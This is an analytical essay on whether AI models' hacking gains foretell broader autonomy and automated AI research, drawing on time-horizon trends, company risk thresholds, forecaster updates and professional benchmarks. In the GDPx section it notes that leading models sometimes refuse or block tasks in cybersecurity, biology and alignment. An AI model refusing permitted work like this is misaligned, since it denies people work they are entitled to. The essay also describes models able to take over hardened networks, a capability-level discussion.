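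The same delay affects METR's later work. METR (2026) concluded by 23 September that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The public learned this on 9 November.

### Predicting the horizon from general scores

Donahue's article is unusually useful because it predicted Mythos Preview's horizon before METR published one. It took 14 models released since late 2024, combined each one's benchmark results into a single ability score, and fitted a line from that score to METR's horizons. None of the benchmarks Donahue shows is a hacking test. The line predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. (The page carries the date 7 April but mentions a release on 8 April, so Donahue must have edited it, though still without a METR result to go on.)

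METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours". General scores seem to have been enough to predict this, so adding the hacking results would not have improved the forecast.

That reading gives Donahue's method too much credit, because METR's interval is so wide that many other forecasts would also have fallen inside it. Curves of different shapes gave predictions from 7.7 to 27 hours, and only the lowest fell outside. The main method had also predicted about nine hours for Opus 4.6, while METR measured 12.

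It is possible to estimate what a cyber-based forecast would have been. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in hacking and perhaps two and a half months ahead in general capability. Suppose the extra lead in hacking had carried over fully to METR's tasks:

- 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 months of extra progress
- 4.5 ÷ 4.2 months per doubling ≈ 1.1 doublings
- 16 hours × 2^1.1 ≈ 34 hours

METR's interval includes both 16 and 34 hours. Mythos Preview was the best chance so far to test whether hacking scores improve a general forecast, but METR's tasks were too short to tell.

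An earlier study used models' general ability to predict their hacking ability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. They then used release dates to predict a general rating, and that rating to predict scores in software engineering, hacking and AI research. They expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, by the start of 2026. The best score Donahue lists for a model released by then is 80.9%. The forecast used no cyber data and missed by about six points. That makes it a reasonable baseline, and someone would have to show that adding cyber scores reduces the error.

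### Which thresholds companies reached first

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for both hacking and AI research, so the order in which a company's models reach them seems like a way to test whether hacking comes first.

Cyber results came first at OpenAI, which treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability but not in self-improvement. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it could no longer rule out that Astra would reach Critical, its top cyber level, and announced on 1 September that the model had. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without a person guiding each step, or can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when given only a goal.

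At Anthropic, the order may have been the reverse, with cyber capabilities coming first. On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. According to the blog post, Anthropic kept the model in the lower risk category of its framework, but in early November it stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research.

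According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automation. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Two companies with similar models thus reached the thresholds in opposite orders, which suggests that the order depends mostly on where each company set its thresholds. The evidence required also differs. A company can show that a model meets OpenAI's cyber definition with a few successful attacks in a test, but to show that research has doubled in speed, it needs months of data and a way to rule out other causes, such as more computing power. Even if a model gained both abilities on the same day, the company would probably record the cyber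 threshold first.

The record on AI research has been slow and disputed:

- In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research. One problem was a staff survey with too small a sample.
- In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.
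- In September, Anthropic still assessed the risk from automated research as low for Fable 5.1, and the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with trends.
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

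If METR is right about July, Anthropic reached its research threshold before OpenAI rated any model Critical in cyber. The public announcements came in the opposite order. A threshold date helps show which precautions a company should be taking, but it is poor evidence of which ability developed first.

### What forecasters cited

If cyber milestones were a good early sign of wider autonomy, professional AI forecasters should find them useful. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published three updates in 2026 that can be used to test this.

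*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, five days before Mythos Preview came out, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reasons were METR's newer horizons, a faster doubling time and how impressive Opus 4.6 was. The software evidence had therefore shortened the forecast before the hacking results appeared. Cotra had reacted the same way in March. Her January median guess for the best software horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but after Opus 4.6 she expected over 100.

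By August the group had had four months to consider the hacking results, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. Its new evidence was how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI earns.

The large revision came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single source for the change. The forecasting methods they list extrapolate from research judgement, programmers' speed-up, Anthropic's automation levels and general capability scores, and none uses a hacking score.

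Patel's essay came out in the same week, though he had been moving towards earlier dates for the previous three months. He opens with METR's report, Anthropic's 26% and a rise in daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's heaviest internal users, from about $1,000 to over $7,000. He then argues at length from mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours, and hacking isn't among the reasons he leads with.

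Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years and "much bigger" than the attack on Hugging Face.

The forecasters may have overlooked good evidence, and they were mostly predicting the automation of AI research, for which they had more direct measures. Arguably, they should have paid more attention to hacking. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the speedup the group later inferred from METR's report. Someone who had treated Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability as a sign of general acceleration would have come closer.

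But the same warning was available in the general scores. Donahue notes that the Mythos Preview system card included Anthropic's capability index, on which the company's recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one placed the break. The index combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, some of which may well test hacking. Anthropic cautioned that it didn't know whether the trend would continue. Still, a forecaster who had extended the trend in April would have expected roughly the acceleration that METR reported in November, without using Mythos Preview's hacking results separately.

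## Whether the ability carries over to work without quick checks

The measures that led forecasters to revise their predictions in 2026 mostly concern work with clear results, such as code, proofs and benchmark scores. A month-long research project also involves choosing a question, judging whether an early result is interesting and deciding when to give up. It can take months to learn whether those choices were good. If hacking skill carries over to that kind of work, the models that lead at hacking should do well at it too.

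Several tests from November 2026 are relevant to whether hacking ability carries over to work without quick checks. Some included two of the strongest hacking models available, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's most capable public model for cybersecurity engineering.

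### METR's November report

METR needed new tasks because its old ones had become too easy. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR first responded with Time Horizon 1.1, which applied the same method to a larger set of tasks. In March, Cotra wrote that even this benchmark was nearly saturated, and that METR had guessed human completion times more often for long tasks than for short ones.

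The November report by Kinniment and colleagues covers two kinds of task. The first extends the time-horizon work to much longer tasks, using estimates of how long they would take people. On this scale, the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. The second is open-ended work related to automating AI research, which has no simple test of success.

Estimated human times make the length of a horizon uncertain, but they affect its growth much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts made them 28% to 47%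 longer. If the November figure is equally robust, the doubling time is between about 3.2 and 4.0 months.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out another bias, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Their times would then be too short for an ordinary expert, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

The models did much worse on open-ended work. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models seem to trail experts in judgement when feedback is unclear or slow.

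METR's staff design evaluations, so they are well placed to judge this work. But they also know which evaluations METR already has and what it needs next. A model may not, and some of the failures could come from missing that information. The philosophy result is harder to interpret, because a model that disagrees with human raters about an argument isn't necessarily wrong.

The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year ago the best were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would need for their own work, since they found none of the designs useful. A change in verbal grade is also not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

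The most useful comparison for the dispute about hacking would be between each model's cyber score and its judgement score, but METR's verdicts are too coarse for that. Opus 5.5, the model that reached the bar, is not Anthropic's strongest model at hacking.

### Six models at Epoch AI

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, which is largely collecting data about AI and publishing analysis of it. None of the six met the employee standard used for comparison, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

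This result shows that a model can be good enough to take over a hardened network without being good enough for ordinary office work. GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over at least the one network tested, but it fell short of the employee standard. The result is equally a problem for relying on general scores, because the same two models lead on those. The employee standard may require something that both kinds of benchmark miss, or it may be a higher level of the same ability. Because no model reached the pass mark, the result doesn't show how far below it the models are, which is also the limitation of a cyber range that no model solves.

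In 2025, Epoch AI had given a reason to expect such failures when it asked why models with one-hour horizons hadn't automated most one-hour tasks. Its main example was email, where a model can write a good message in seconds but lacks context such as what two colleagues agreed over lunch, the user's schedule for the week, or which job offers the user would consider. Fixing this may require an office to change how it records conversations, which a better model can't do alone.

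Missing context affects people too. METR's outside contractors were far slower than the regular maintainers, and a good contractor might also miss Epoch AI's standard in the first week. A fair test of judgement would therefore give a skilled outsider the same files and instructions as the model. If the outsider met the standard, missing context would be a poor explanation for the model's failure.

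People who have used these models at length tend to be more impressed than the pass mark would suggest. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, and says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. His trials included asking the model to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research. Mowshowitz calls the research interesting and useful. These trials cover more kinds of work than most benchmarks, but a few showcase projects can't give a success rate.

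### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than its competitors about how well agents do work assigned by its own staff. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

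The company's data on what agents write fit that description. 龙 reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展* that agent activity grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Research and infrastructure code grew the most, by about 198,000 tokens per researcher per day. Deciding whether to continue or stop a project takes far fewer words than coding it, which partly explains planning's small share. Researchers may also prefer to make those decisions themselves.

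A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, looks at where the agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives some of its figures:

- Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, without human help.
- They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.
- They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

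Ease of checking doesn't fully explain these results. A company can test whether inference code is fast and gives correct answers, so if quick checks were all that mattered, this work should be among the agents' strengths. The size of the existing codebase and the knowledge needed to change it safely probably matter as well.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest sceptical argument from this data. He compares models' 80% horizons, measured on real work at OpenAI and Google, with the horizons that the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would imply on METR's tasks. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google.

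In his figures for 1 September, the implied horizon for the best models was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. These ratios are larger than the like-for-like ratios of 33 and 41 because they use the best model anywhere. The like-for-like ratios are a better measure of the gap between benchmarks and real work.

A 12-minute horizon may be consistent with an intern that can do several days' work, because OpenAI's definition of an intern covers only well-defined tasks and gives no success rate, while the horizon requires 80% success. On METR's curve, completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks implies a 50% horizon of about two hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of the 50% horizon, compared with about a fifth on METR's own tasks, so OpenAI's agents fail at short tasks more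 often than their results on long ones would suggest.

One explanation is that some of the tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Employees may ask for things that nobody could do, or that an agent can't do without access it lacks. Suppose this is true of 15% of tasks at every length (an invented share). To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones:

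- 0.80 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.94
- With β = 0.6, going from 80% to 94% success takes about 2.3 doublings
- 2^2.3 ≈ 5

If a modest number of tasks were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be five times too short and the 50% horizon about a third too short. That could explain a good part of a 33-fold gap, though not all of it.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Impossible tasks can't explain this as easily, because a constant share of them shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Slower growth would have to come from something else, such as a real lag in ability or a change in the tasks. A change in the tasks is plausible, since OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If staff hand over harder tasks as soon as the agents improve,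 the horizon could stay short while the agents become much more useful. Four months is also a very short period for measuring a trend.

### Professional tasks on GDPx

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November, is one of the few benchmarks that cover both hacking and the professions. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including cybersecurity, law, finance, chip design and materials science (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Fourteen specialised data companies helped to make the tasks. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate.

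The best scores are low:

| Model | GDPx score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (best from any other company) | 10.9% |

The two strong hacking models, Astra and Fable, come first, which supports the view that hacking skill and professional skill go together. With only 206 tasks, the gap between them could easily be chance, but their lead over Google's model is less likely to be. Safeguards probably reduced that lead, because both models sometimes refuse or block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues also published a ranking without those fields, and still judge both models to be well ahead of every other model.

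The models' ranking is therefore much more encouraging for the hacking argument than their scores are. A model that never failed on Zero Energy gets less than a fifth of the available marks. This is partly because legal and finance tasks are graded all or nothing by default, so a contract review that catches nine problems out of ten could score zero. This grading suits a test of autonomy because it shows whether a client could use the work unchecked, but it hides gradual progress.

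Kan and colleagues also describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, even though it leads overall. Their description is consistent with Epoch AI's index, where GPT-6 Astra scored below Fable 5.1 on software. Software is the field where any carryover from hacking ability should be easiest to find.

GDPx only partly tests work without quick checks. A benchmark needs criteria that someone can apply to every answer, and tasks with such criteria are better defined than much professional work.

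### Computer use since 2025

The best historical example of a field that lagged behind is visual computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. In July 2025, METR compared horizons across domains using nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall score was available for a benchmark, METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. The method is rough, and METR warned that the result for any one benchmark was noisy.

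Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that visual computer use lagged by about two years. That is consistent with the gap in horizons, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon growing at that rate becomes 2.3 times as long, while one that doubles every four months becomes 64 times as long. In 2025, therefore, computer use was behind but improving at a similar rate, while self-driving was falling further behind. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it had too few domains with short horizons to say whether those domains would catch up or stagnate.

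Computer use has improved a lot since then. On the original OSWorld benchmark, people needed a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best systems scored a little over 40%. The companies now use a successor, OSWorld 2.0. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% and ran for about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

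The 40 minutes is the model's running time, not a time horizon, and the two benchmarks' percentages aren't comparable. But agents that need 40 minutes per task are almost certainly doing longer jobs than the two-minute jobs of 2025. If the time horizon for computer use had kept doubling every four months from two minutes in March 2025, it would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. The new results are consistent with that, though confirming it would require timing humans on OSWorld 2.0.

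Inaccurate mouse clicks seem to have been one very specific obstacle. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures to them. GPT-6 Astra now scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. Clicking was probably not the whole problem, since METR found that models did about as badly on a web benchmark where they could read the page as text.

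The rapid catch-up may also reflect easy early gains. If computer-use tasks barely get harder between 2 and 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's software tasks, models could go from a two-minute horizon to half an hour with little real improvement, and progress could then slow.

Hacking skill doesn't seem to have driven progress in computer use. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic chose not to train on cyber tasks, scores 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, only 2.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, computer use rose by seven points, while success on AISI's hardest range went from none to all completed runs. The model that leads in cyber also leads in computer use, but by a much smaller margin than its hacking results would predict. This progress shows that a lagging field can catch up. But a program can check most computer-use outcomes, such as whether the right file or setting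 changed, so it doesn't show that judgement will catch up too.

### Late, or dependent on something else?

The simplest hopeful reading is that AI progress in other fields is following the same path as in hacking and software, a year or more behind. Computer use is the best example, and the order of models on GDPx and the improvement in evaluation design also fit. If this reading is right, a cyber milestone is an early sign of what models will later do in other fields, even if hacking contributes nothing to those later gains.

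Alternatively, work without quick checks may depend on abilities that cyber tests hardly measure, such as choosing a good question or knowing what a colleague needs. Models would then keep improving at hacking without improving as much in those abilities. METR's results on judgement tasks and Naam's figures give some support to this view. Epoch AI also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models using automatic checks, and warned that it may not extend to tasks without such checks. One programming benchmark that didn't let models use outside tools showed no similar acceleration, though it had too little early data for a confident conclusion.

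A long time horizon in one field needn't imply anything about ability in another. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that a time-horizon analysis based on chess would have given computers in the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Some researchers saw chess as an important step towards general intelligence, but progress at chess did not bring progress at office work. Today's hacking models are far more general than chess programs, since the same model can also write a contract or analyse data, so the comparison greatly overstates the risk that hacking ability won't carry over to other work.

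Rough forecasts for the next year can make the disagreement testable. The "following" column of the table assumes horizons on other work grow tenfold in a year, as they would at METR's 3.6-month doubling time. The "slow" column uses the self-driving rate of 0.6 doublings a year. For GDPx, both columns treat the tasks as equally long and use a slope of 0.6, so those forecasts are only illustrative.

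| Measure | Autumn 2026 | A year later, if other fields are following | A year later, if progress is slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 18 minutes |
| Best GDPx score | 19% | 64% | 26% |
| Evaluations designed by AI | Borderline, none useful to METR | METR uses some of them | Still borderline |
| Epoch AI's employee standard | None of six models meets it | The best models meet it | The best models still fall short |

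The GDPx row is the weakest evidence on this question, because companies can train on similar tasks once a benchmark becomes popular. METR noted in 2025 that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to improve on than real work. It didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates, and that is still the main open question. METR also noted that benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, so even higher scores in every row would leave much of the economy untested.

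The evidence so far favours "late" for well-defined work such as computer use, and weakly favours "dependent on something else" for research judgement. The evidence on research judgement is weak mostly because there are few repeated measurements. METR has two verbal grades a year apart, Naam has four months of company data, and Epoch AI has one round of pass marks.

OpenAI's internal horizon would be the most informative of the four to repeat, provided the company used a fixed sample of past tasks and removed the impossible ones. If the horizon stayed below half an hour through 2027 while models went on to beat defended cyber ranges, it would be very hard to argue that the rest of AI research was only a little behind hacking. Sceptics would face the opposite problem if it reached two hours, because they would have to explain why abilities that cyber tests supposedly don't measure had grown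 at the same rate as the ones they do.
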